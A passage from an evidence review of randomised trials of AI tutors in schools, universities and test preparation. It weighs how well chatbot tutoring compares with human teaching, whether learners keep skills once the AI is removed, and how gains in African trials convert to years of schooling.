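The first row is close to a measure of assisted performance, because pupils had just discussed the same question with a tutor. The last row is the most informative, because pupils answered a question on a new topic without help. Pupils tutored by supervised LearnLM scored 5.5 percentage points higher than those tutored by humans, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher. This is weak evidence that LearnLM was better, and fairly good evidence that it was not much worse. The test was a single multiple-choice question, usually taken soon after the chat, so it provides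 little evidence about retention. In its newsletter, Eedi called the trial "a small first study" and said it was not definitive proof that AI tutoring works.

The supervising teachers approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. No pupil used LearnLM on its own, so the trial can't support the conclusion FutureEd's *From the Field* draws from it, that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". At a 76.4% approval rate, a chat with five LearnLM messages would have only a 26% chance of going through without a larger edit, if each approval were independent. Edits probably cluster in difficult chats, so the true share of chats without a larger edit would be higher, but many pupils must have had some help from a teacher.

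The teachers' edits give some idea of how LearnLM would have done without them. They found only five factual errors in all the drafts and nothing harmful, so accuracy would have suffered little. About 44% of their edits changed the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 20% or so changed the tone. One teacher said pupils often got frustrated and lost all interest in the question, so she had to step in. Without supervision, the main risk was probably that teenagers would give up. An adult who badly wants to learn a skill might put up with a few unnecessary questions.

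LearnLM also had an easier job than most tutors. Each wrong option on Eedi's platform corresponds to a known misconception, and the software gave LearnLM the pupil's probable misconception. This avoided much of the diagnosis that is difficult for language models working from a student's handwritten work. The researchers acknowledge that this approach suits mathematics because mathematics questions have precise answers, and that it may not suit subjects that depend on interpretation.

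The study may have understated LearnLM's advantage because the same teachers both supervised LearnLM and tutored alone. Several said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from its drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the two kinds of tutoring would have become more alike.

Eedi has since started a larger trial, described in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). Eedi plans to assign about 1,200 pupils to written help, a human tutor or one of two versions of an AI tutor for a full term, and to measure their learning with an independent standardized test. The trial should show whether small gains after each chat add up. But humans will review the AI's messages, so even an excellent result would not show how well the AI teaches alone.

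### Tutors with no supervisor

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, did test AI without supervision. It recruited adults, mostly of student age, to practise for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Participants took a test of mathematical or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with a tutor, and then took a second test with new questions. The study randomly assigned them either a language model in a text chat or a human expert on a video call. A control group watched unrelated videos instead.

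The 2,383 participants learned about equally well from AI and human tutors. People with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, or roughly 0.3 SD. They gained 0.58 points less than people with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The human tutors were a strong comparison, since they had either written GRE questions professionally or taught for the test for at least five years. Unlike the Harvard tutor, the AI tutors did not depend on a teacher's notes, since they had only brief instructions and had to plan the lessons themselves.

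The word "equivalent" calls for caution. The researchers counted two groups as equivalent if they were confident that the difference was under 0.25 SD, which is about the size of the whole effect in Google's trial in Sierra Leone. The combined results and the mathematics results met that standard comfortably, but the verbal reasoning results did not. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, compared with 2,139 with an AI. Northcutt and colleagues also dropped 186 AI sessions in which people had sent too few messages or tried too few problems, and they describe no similar rule for the human lessons. Dropping those sessions probably made the AI look a little better. The researchers' employer, Handshake AI, paid for the study.

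The control group did no practice, so some of the gain over it may have come from doing an hour of GRE problems rather than from tutoring. That doesn't affect the comparison between human and AI tutors. But the second test again came immediately after the lesson, and the GRE is one of the most thoroughly documented exams.

The tutors differed far more in cost than in how much their students learned. The cheapest model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about seven cents a session, while a human tutor typically costs $75 an hour. When tested individually, Gemma also narrowly passed the test of equivalence with the human tutors, but the researchers did not correct for having tested many models. Gemma is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. If models like this can teach a subject well, a company can't stop someone from learning it by closing their account.

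Some comparisons favour human tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a study in which AI maths teaching was fast and mostly accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), apparently about the same study, adds that one AI tool struggled to give good feedback. In simulated surgery, however, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* found a small advantage for AI over expert instructors, with low certainty. AI tutors therefore seem able to match good human tutors over an hour or so in some well-documented subjects, though not all of them do.

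### Does the conversation add anything?

A chatbot that teaches better than a class or as well as a tutor may do so partly because its materials are good, since a well-designed worksheet can also teach. Two small German studies tested this by giving the comparison group similar materials without a chatbot.

Henze, Lademann and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Supported Data Analysis Boosts Student Motivation and Reduces Stress in Physics Education*, randomly assigned 50 student teachers in Cologne to use either a chatbot or Excel to analyse data from pendulum experiments. The chatbot gave hints and asked questions but was not supposed to give a full solution. Both groups worked from the same printed tasks, which led them through the analysis step by step. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

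In a 2024 preprint by Henze, Bresges and Becker-Genschow, the chatbot group improved from 7.64 to 9.92 out of 18 questions and the Excel group from 7.72 to 8.96. The chatbot group's extra gain of about one question is roughly 0.3 SD, which a trial with 25 people in each group could easily miss. On the six questions about data analysis, the skill they had practised, both groups improved by exactly one point. The study compared the chatbot with a spreadsheet and a good worksheet, so it can't show whether the chatbot would match a teacher.

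The chatbot group reported much less stress and frustration and more motivation, yet did not learn detectably more, which shows that enjoyment is a poor guide to learning. The Harvard students also found their tutor more engaging than class, but that alone would be weak evidence that it taught them better.

The second study separated the conversation from the material more cleanly. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 86 students at Göttingen a problem on electric fields. One group received a document with a worked example, a full solution with each step explained. Another went through the same example with a chatbot that discussed their answers and took questions. A third had only the lecture notes.

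| Material | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later (57 students) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example with chatbot | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| Worked example as a document | 66% | 72% | 81% |
| Lecture notes | 59% | 67% | 65% |

The chatbot group gained most at first, but the differences in gains were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). That group also started lowest and had the most room to improve. After four weeks, the document group scored significantly higher than the lecture-notes group, while the two groups with worked examples did not differ significantly from each other. The later scores are hard to interpret because a third of the students did not come back and the document group had been ahead from the start. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition but analysed students individually, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The chatbot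 ran on a small open model, and a better one might have helped more.

The retention test is still useful, since the Harvard, British and GRE studies had none. Over the month, the chatbot group lost little of what it had learned, but nothing suggests that conversation made the learning last longer than reading did.

Students could choose their materials for a later homework problem, and 46 of those who had taken part in the first stage reported what they used. In each of the original groups, 62% to 71% used only the document, and at most 8% used only the chatbot. Perhaps a clear written solution was all they needed. Someone learning a skill that experts have never written down would have no such document, but the Göttingen chatbot would not have helped them much either, because the instructors had written its worked example too.

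## Do novice programmers keep the skill when the AI is taken away?

Most of the tutors described so far withheld answers or had a teacher checking their messages. An ordinary chatbot will solve an exercise outright if a student asks, so good results with the chatbot can hide how poorly the student would do without it.

### A mathematics trial in Türkiye

The best-known test of this problem was in school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, some with a tutor built on the same model, and the rest without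 AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot got 48% more practice problems right than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the tutor got 127% more practice problems right, and their test scores matched those of pupils without AI.

The loss looks smaller as an effect size. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put it at 0.19 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The two figures are compatible because the 17% is relative to the average score of pupils without AI, while the effect size is relative to the spread of scores. In a hypothetical example where those pupils averaged 30 points out of 100 with an SD of 27, a 17% drop would be about 5 points, or 0.19 SD.

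The tutor gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions, and it made fewer mistakes than the plain chatbot. We can't tell from the trial how much each difference helped. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so wrong answers would probably do less damage now, but a more accurate chatbot is also more tempting to copy from. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), suggests that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

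The hints largely removed the loss but produced no gain, even though pupils with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI. Perhaps pupils still relied on the hints for the hardest part of the thinking. Practice scores were a bad guide to learning, and pupils seem to have trusted them. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. People who teach themselves have the same problem, and they often have no exam to show them what they haven't learned.

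### Five months of Python in Taipei

Programming is closer to a practical skill than most school subjects are, because a program either works or doesn't. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longest trials, the Taiwanese course in which some students got practice problems in an adaptive order and others in a fixed one. The course taught Python programming at ten high schools in Taipei for about five months in 2025. Students could earn a certificate that counted towards college applications.

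The tutor ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to withhold answers until a pupil had made a substantial effort. The website blocked copying and pasting. The final exam was on paper, with no digital devices allowed. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

Both groups had the tutor throughout, so the trial doesn't compare tutoring with no tutoring. The gap of 0.15 SD between the two orders could have appeared whether the tutor helped all the pupils a great deal or held them all back, as the plain chatbot did in Türkiye.

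The adaptive order needed a more complex method than ordinary knowledge tracing. Beginners rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a punctuation mistake, so software that checked only whether first answers were right would have rated nearly everyone as never learning. Chung's software instead used a language model to count serious attempts and to judge whether pupils asked the tutor for explanations or just for answers. It used these measures to estimate each pupil's starting level, learning speed and ceiling, then chose among four levels of difficulty.

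Chung and colleagues say the gain is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. The gain from the order of the problems would then equal more time in school than the whole course took. The conversion assumes that pupils gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year, which may be reasonable for general school tests but not for a new subject, where beginners improve quickly. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, students who spent up to 35 minutes on an unfamiliar topic without AI improved by about 1 SD, which would be three to five years of school by the same conversion.

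The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but pupils with the adaptive order spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for essentially all of the gain. The trial did not randomise how hard pupils worked, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison itself. If the analysis is right, the adaptive order made pupils practise more rather than learn more per hour. That is valuable in a school, where many pupils do the minimum, but it would not shorten training for someone who already practises all day.

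Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations from the adaptive order, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Fixed sequences probably suit the typical pupil in a class but leave beginners behind.

### Trials that took the AI away

Other programming trials compared AI with no AI, or with another kind of help. *Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026) describes one by Bassner and colleagues, in which computer science students solved a programming task with no AI, with a general chatbot that could write the code, or with Iris, a tutor that gives advice but doesn't reveal the solution. Walker and colleagues summarize two much smaller trials. In one, by Chen and colleagues, beginner and intermediate students used either ChatGPT or ordinary online resources. In the other, by Gardella and colleagues, people programmed with either a human partner or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

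Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, ran two laboratory experiments in which students learned to code with or without a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin's trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested working developers on a programming library they had never used. (A library is a collection of ready-made code for other programs to use.)

| Trial | Learners | Comparison | With the AI | Learning or unassisted result |
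| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* | 52 developers | Chatbot or no AI | All 26 finished both tasks, against 22 of 26 | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% |
| Bassner and colleagues | Computer science students | Iris, general chatbot or no AI | Better exercise scores and less frustration with either AI | No extra learning or better comprehension |
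| Chen and colleagues | 24 Canadian undergraduates | ChatGPT or other online resources | Beginners did better | Beginners understood no more; intermediates generally understood less |
| Gardella and colleagues | 22 novice and intermediate programmers | Copilot or human partner | Better performance and lower workload | No better alone about a week later |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Students in two laboratory experiments | Chatbot or no chatbot | Some students covered more topics | No overall effect |

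The AI usually improved people's work while they had it, but never clearly improved what they could do afterwards. The trials with 22 and 24 people could detect only very large differences, so their results are compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate loss. Gardella's participants declined more between the two sessions if they had used Copilot, but they had started higher because Copilot was helping them, so the larger decline doesn't show that they ended up worse.

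Lehmann and colleagues found no overall effect, but two opposite effects may have cancelled out. They split learning into the number of topics a student covers and how well the student understands each one. Students who had the chatbot solve their exercises covered more topics but understood each less well, while those who asked it for explanations covered no more topics but understood them better. In an invented example, a student who covers 12 topics and can answer half the questions on each does as well on a test of everything as one who covers 10 and can answer 60%. The chatbot also helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less, which is a bad sign for novices.

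The same researchers studied 113 students on two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They couldn't see who was using ChatGPT, so they had it write 50 solutions to each homework question and measured how similar each student's code was to the closest one. They also used ChatGPT outages, which interrupted access for reasons unrelated to the students. Students who had relied more on ChatGPT for earlier questions did worse later in the course. But the study measured performance by homework grades, which averaged 95%, and students could still use ChatGPT for that homework. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about what they could do alone.

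One exception to this pattern is a study in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices an AI that wrote code for introductory Python tasks. Mayr reports that these novices completed more tasks and scored higher than novices without the AI, and did no worse on later tasks when neither group had it. Contractor and Reyes report that the AI group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test of modifying code a week later. People who can barely write a working program may learn something useful from a few examples that run.

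### Developers learning a new library

The trial by Shen and Tamkin gives the most detail on what people did with the AI. The participants had coded in Python for at least a year, and more than half had seven or more years of coding experience, so they were novices only with Trio, a library that helps a program run several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions.

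Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports averages of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

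The quiz came straight after the tasks. It had no code-writing questions, so it measured understanding and the ability to find errors rather than the full skill of programming with Trio. A low score also matters less for a developer who can keep using the AI. Still, Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result went against its commercial interest.

Earlier pilot studies help explain why the AI saved so little time. In one with 20 people, the AI group was much faster, and 90% of them finished both tasks, compared with 60% of the group without AI. Many of the people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax rather than Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, and most of the speed advantage disappeared. Beginners often get stuck on syntax, so AI might save them more time than it saved these developers. But the pilot's AI group scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz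 than the group without AI, although an estimate from 20 people is very uncertain.

In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, many people in an online trial's no-AI group may secretly use AI, which would hide much of any benefit or harm.

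From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
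| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who relied on the AI to do the work averaged about 33%, and the 12 who used it to understand the work averaged about 69%. People who had no AI averaged 67%, almost the same as the second group, so asking for explanations was associated with no more learning than working without AI. The participants chose how to use the AI, so the more capable or more curious ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and an average of 86% from two people is very weak evidence.

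Many developers now use AI agents that write and run code with little conversation. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to harm learning more than a chatbot does, because chatbot users must at least think about what to ask. Their trial did not test this prediction.

### Why finished code teaches so little

A simple explanation from Anderson's theory of skill is that learners become fluent in the steps they carry out, so someone who pastes in finished code mainly practises asking for code. Explanations help only if the learner then uses them to write or repair code.

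A trial by Sankaranarayanan, which Mayr describes, supports this more directly than the six groups do, because the conditions differed in how learners could use the AI. Novices worked without AI, with unrestricted AI, or with AI that they could use only after explaining what they intended to do. All of them then had to find and fix a race condition without AI. A race condition is an error that appears only when parts of a program run in the wrong order. Of the 26 novices in each group, 18 succeeded after working without AI, 16 after using AI with the requirement to explain, and 6 after unrestricted use. Even in groups this small, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 18 and 6. The requirement to explain seems to have prevented most of the loss, but again learners did no better than those who had worked without AI.

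An AI tutor that withholds complete solutions may not be enough for novices to keep the skill. Tsinghua University's *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial in which 54 students learned competitive programming (writing programs to solve puzzles) with one of three AI systems. The first was an unrestricted chatbot. The second was the same model acting as a teacher and refusing to give complete solutions. The third also refused, but included a workspace where students could run and correct their own code. On two new problems a week later, students who had learned with the workspace averaged 68 out of 100, those with the unrestricted chatbot 62, and those with the AI teacher but no workspace 50.

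These differences could be due to chance, and only 54 of the 140 students recruited finished the study. But experts who regraded the programs found a clearer advantage for the workspace over the teacher. Students with the workspace fully solved an average of 1.1 of the two problems, against 0.5 for those with the teacher. That would make sense if students learn something from running a program and seeing it fail that they can't learn from a hint. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether any of the three systems beat ordinary practice.

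People may not use AI in the way that teaches them most, even when they can. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was taken away. This may be partly because people who were struggling asked more.

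Walker's review includes a natural experiment on an online mathematics platform that avoids this difficulty. Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the word problems relative to the graph problems, and did relatively worse on them in supervised tests. This is fairly strong evidence that students were skipping useful practice, since the same students faced both kinds of problem. But it is indirect, because nobody recorded who had used a chatbot.

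Longer-term data on programmers are more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The elite users may use AI to support their practice rather than replace it, or they may be people who would have improved under almost any conditions.

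Studies like this are rare because companies collect plenty of data on how people use AI but very little on what they can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls this the stock–formation gap, meaning that the available data cover how people use the skills they have but not how they form new ones. Controlled trials do measure skill formation, but only in small numbers of people and usually for an hour or two.

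### How long does the learning last?

Most of these trials tested people immediately. Contractor and Reyes ran one of the better tests of retention, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as blockchain or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They were randomly assigned to be allowed AI or not, and about two-thirds of those allowed to use it did. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

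Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher on the second. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations, because scores were less spread out on the second test, which had more questions. Cheating could account for up to about a third of the first gap, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test.

This was an ordinary chatbot with no teaching design, like the one that did harm in Türkiye, but the students may have used it differently. Among those who used it, about half mainly asked for explanations, and about a third had it write for them. Students who had it write for them produced essays 0.54 SD better than those of students without AI while the chatbot was available, but only 0.02 SD better a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. On the second knowledge test, the estimated gain was 0.29 SD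 for students who had asked for explanations and 0.19 SD for those who had it write. These estimates are too imprecise to show which group gained more, and the students had again chosen how to use the chatbot. The test also measured knowledge of a topic rather than a procedural skill.

Other follow-ups within a week had mixed results. In Walker's review, 58 American high school students who studied neuroscience with an interactive AI textbook still did better than students with an ordinary digital textbook three to seven days later. Kazemitabaar's novices also kept their advantage for a week. Gardella's programmers showed no advantage after about the same time, and a trial of an AI tutor in American schools found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test.

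There is less evidence about retention after a month or more. At Göttingen, students who had discussed a worked example with a chatbot remembered most of it after four weeks, but so did those who had read it. *AI Cosmos* also describes a trial in which students prepared for a law exam with AI. About four weeks later, the researchers retested 54 of them, and the 18 who had used an ordinary chatbot still scored about 15 points above their starting level. People can therefore still remember after a month what they studied with AI, but every student in the law trial had used AI, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered more without it.

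Gains can also disappear by the end of a course. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated animations explaining code with the same explanations as text, in introductory programming courses at two universities. The animations raised scores on exercises immediately afterwards among 151 students at Delft, mostly on one topic, but not among 961 at Toronto. Final exam scores did not differ significantly between the animation and text groups at either university. A few short animations may be too small a part of a nine- or twelve-week course to have a visible effect on the exam.

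In the longest of these follow-ups, Barcaui (2025) had Brazilian undergraduates prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. According to Walker and colleagues, the students with ChatGPT finished the presentation faster but did worse on the test. They may have forgotten more, or learned less to begin with because the AI did part of the work. This result doesn't contradict Middlebury's, because the two trials differed in the task, the delay and how students used the AI.

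Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI last longer than this. This gap in the evidence matters most for rare steps, such as dealing with an unusual fault, where a learner may have to rely on something they practised months before. It matters less for steps a learner repeats every week, because practice keeps those fresh however they were first taught.

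## What do the gains in African classrooms amount to?

Researchers have tested AI tutors in schools in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana, for between six weeks and about seven months, and reported gains in all three countries. They equated the gains to 1.5 to 2 extra years of schooling in Nigeria, 1.2 to 1.7 in Sierra Leone and about one in Ghana. The gains are probably real, at least in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but the year figures are large mainly because pupils in poorer countries learn little in an ordinary school year. The figures therefore don't show that an AI tutor can generally do in weeks what a school does in years, or that a similar coach could remove most of an apprenticeship.

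### Three ways to put an AI tutor in a school

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible pupils, who were typically 15, volunteered for an after-school English programme. A lottery gave places to 657 of them, and the other 671 got no extra lessons. Over six weeks, the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions in which pairs of pupils shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor rather than give answers. They then walked around the room keeping pupils on task, but did not teach the lesson themselves.

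In Google's trial in Sierra Leone, the AI replaced some ordinary teaching instead of adding to it. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 classrooms at 12 schools, and the main analysis covers the 1,423 who took a mathematics test both before and after. For nine weeks in late 2025, half of the classrooms were supposed to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in the other classrooms had received the same training but taught as usual, and many teachers taught both kinds of class.

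*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp. Rori resembles the older kind of tutor, with a fixed curriculum of over 500 short lessons, and it responds to a wrong answer with a hint and then a worked solution. It also uses language models to interpret what pupils type and to hold more open conversations. Rising Academies, the school network that built Rori, also ran the schools in the trial. Researchers randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to go without it. Pupils at the five schools used it for an hour a week during study hall, and 477 pupils across all eleven schools took a test in February 2023 and again in August.

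| Trial | Subject | Time with the AI | Pupils analysed | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | English | 18 hours offered, 72% average attendance | 654 | 0.24 SD in English, 0.31 SD overall |
| Sierra Leone | Mathematics | 12 hours requested, about 15 used | 1,423 | 0.26 SD |
| Ghana | Mathematics | One hour a week for up to seven months | 477 | 0.36 SD |

### How solid are the gains?

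The 0.31 SD gain in Nigeria comes from a paper test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Pupils also did 0.31 SD better on the AI questions alone, which is unsurprising after six weeks of using a chatbot. In English, the subject of the programme, they gained 0.24 SD. They also did 0.21 SD better on their schools' third-term English exam, which covered the whole year's work. This result is encouraging because the researchers did not write the exam around their programme.

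About 64% of the Nigerian pupils with places in the programme took the researchers' test, but only 50% of those without places did, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. To check, De Simone and colleagues dropped either the best or the worst scorers from the programme group until both groups were missing the same share of pupils. The English gain stayed between 0.20 and 0.24 SD, so the missing pupils probably don't explain it.

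A bigger worry is that one school, with nearly a third of the pupils, produced much of the effect. Without that school, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, which implies a gain of 0.6 to 0.7 SD at that school. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and does not by itself halve it. According to *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), World Bank analysts reran the code and got the same results, which rules out slips in the calculation but doesn't explain why one school did so much better than the rest.

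Google's estimate for Sierra Leone is imprecise, with a wide 95% interval. According to the trial's plan, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), the trial could reliably detect effects of 0.257 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.12 SD, a trial of this size would usually miss it, and would find a statistically significant gain only if chance roughly doubled the estimate. The result also depends on the method of analysis. Without an adjustment for earlier scores, the gain is 0.22 SD and not statistically significant, while a comparison of each group's progress gives 0.32 SD.

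All of the gain in Sierra Leone came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, pupils with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than pupils without it. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so this may be chance, but an AI tutor that reliably produced more than a year of extra learning should have helped both grades.

Ghana's gain is the largest and the least certain. Pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 questions out of 35, and pupils without it by 2.1. Henkel and colleagues analysed the scores as if chance had assigned each pupil separately, when it had assigned only 11 schools. Pupils at the same school share teachers and much else, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pupils. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

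**1 + (pupils per school − 1) × ICC**

where ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike pupils in the same group are. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), the plan for a later trial of Rori, gives an ICC of 0.09 for the original pupils' first test. With about 43 pupils per school, the variance is then nearly five times as large. After a further allowance for having so few schools, the 95% interval stretches from about zero to 0.73 SD. This is a rough calculation, since pupils' progress may be more or less alike than their scores on the first test, but the published p-value of less than 0.001 is certainly too good. Pupils with Rori were also more likely to miss the second test than pupils without it (30% against 20%).

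All three gains look less exceptional beside other trials of similar size. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) puts the median effect on reading and mathematics in low- and middle-income countries at 0.23 SD in trials with up to 732 pupils, 0.14 SD in those with up to 2,048, and 0.06 SD in those with more than 4,974. Nigeria's English gain is therefore ordinary for a trial that analysed 654 pupils, and the gains in Sierra Leone and Ghana are better than average but not unusual. The Nigerian test was also entirely multiple choice, and Evans and Yuan found effects about twice as large on multiple-choice tests as on tests with open questions. An AI tutor seems to be one of the better options for a school, but not an exceptional one.

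In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who were already doing well gained most. The estimates for Sierra Leone imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil one standard deviation above the average, but only 0.06 SD for a pupil one standard deviation below it. In Taipei, however, beginners gained most from a tutor that chose their problems for them. Perhaps the African pupils needed some prior knowledge to steer a conversation with a chatbot. Google suspects that poor reading was one of the barriers, but its own data don't support this, because weak readers gained about as much as better ones, though a weak reader may have had a partner who could read. Whatever the reason, the pattern is discouraging for complete novices.

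### Turning gains into years

The usual conversion comes from Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, who wanted a unit that a finance minister or a parent could understand. They used reading tests of adults in cities in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam, and compared people who had spent different numbers of years at school. On average, each extra year went with a reading score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher, depending on the method. The conversion is then a simple division:

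**equivalent years of schooling = gain ÷ normal gain in a year**

For Sierra Leone, 0.258 ÷ 0.21 is 1.2 years and 0.258 ÷ 0.15 is 1.7 years, which is the range that Google reports.

De Simone and colleagues got Nigeria's 1.5 to 2 years by converting two different gains at the slower rate of roughly 0.15 SD a year. The English gain became 1.5 years, and the overall gain of 0.31 SD became 2 years. Converting only the overall gain, at both rates, would give nearly the same range, 1.5 to 2.1 years. But converting the overall gain makes little sense, because the overall score includes knowledge of AI and the conversion rate comes from adults' reading. The English gain alone gives 1.1 to 1.6 years at the two rates.

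In Ghana, pupils without Rori improved by 2.1 questions between February and August, and pupils with Rori improved by 3.0 questions more than that. Henkel and colleagues compared the two figures and called the extra gain a year or more of learning. At Evans and Yuan's rates, the same gain of 0.36 SD would equal 1.7 to 2.4 years.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much pupils normally learn in a year. Evans and Yuan estimate that an extra year of school goes with about 0.3 SD in reading in Finland, and with about the same in Texas on the state's own tests. A World Bank blog post that explains the method uses the example of a child who gains 0.5 SD in a year. At these faster rates, most of the years shrink to months:

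| Normal gain in a year | Nigeria, English (0.24 SD) | Sierra Leone (0.26 SD) | Ghana (0.36 SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 SD (five countries, slower estimate) | 1.6 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.21 SD (five countries, faster estimate) | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.3 SD (Finland) | 10 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 SD (World Bank's example) | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

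The conversion fails when ordinary lessons teach almost nothing. In Sierra Leone, the scores of pupils without Gemini rose by only 0.007 SD over the term, which is indistinguishable from no progress. Dividing 0.258 by 0.007 would imply that the pupils with Gemini gained 37 extra terms of school. That figure is implausible, but it comes from the same division, using the pupils' own classmates as the standard instead of adults in five other countries.

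The standard deviations may not match either. Evans and Yuan measured the spread of reading scores among adults with one to twelve years of schooling, who probably differ more than pupils in one or two grades. If the spread among the adults were one and a half times as wide, a gain of 0.258 SD among pupils would be only 0.17 SD on the adult scale, and Sierra Leone's 1.2 to 1.7 years would become 0.8 to 1.1. The adults also took a reading test, while the pupils in Sierra Leone and Ghana took mathematics tests. Evans and Yuan present their unit as a way to communicate results, and the World Bank post acknowledges that the tests often differ and that five countries can't represent all the others.

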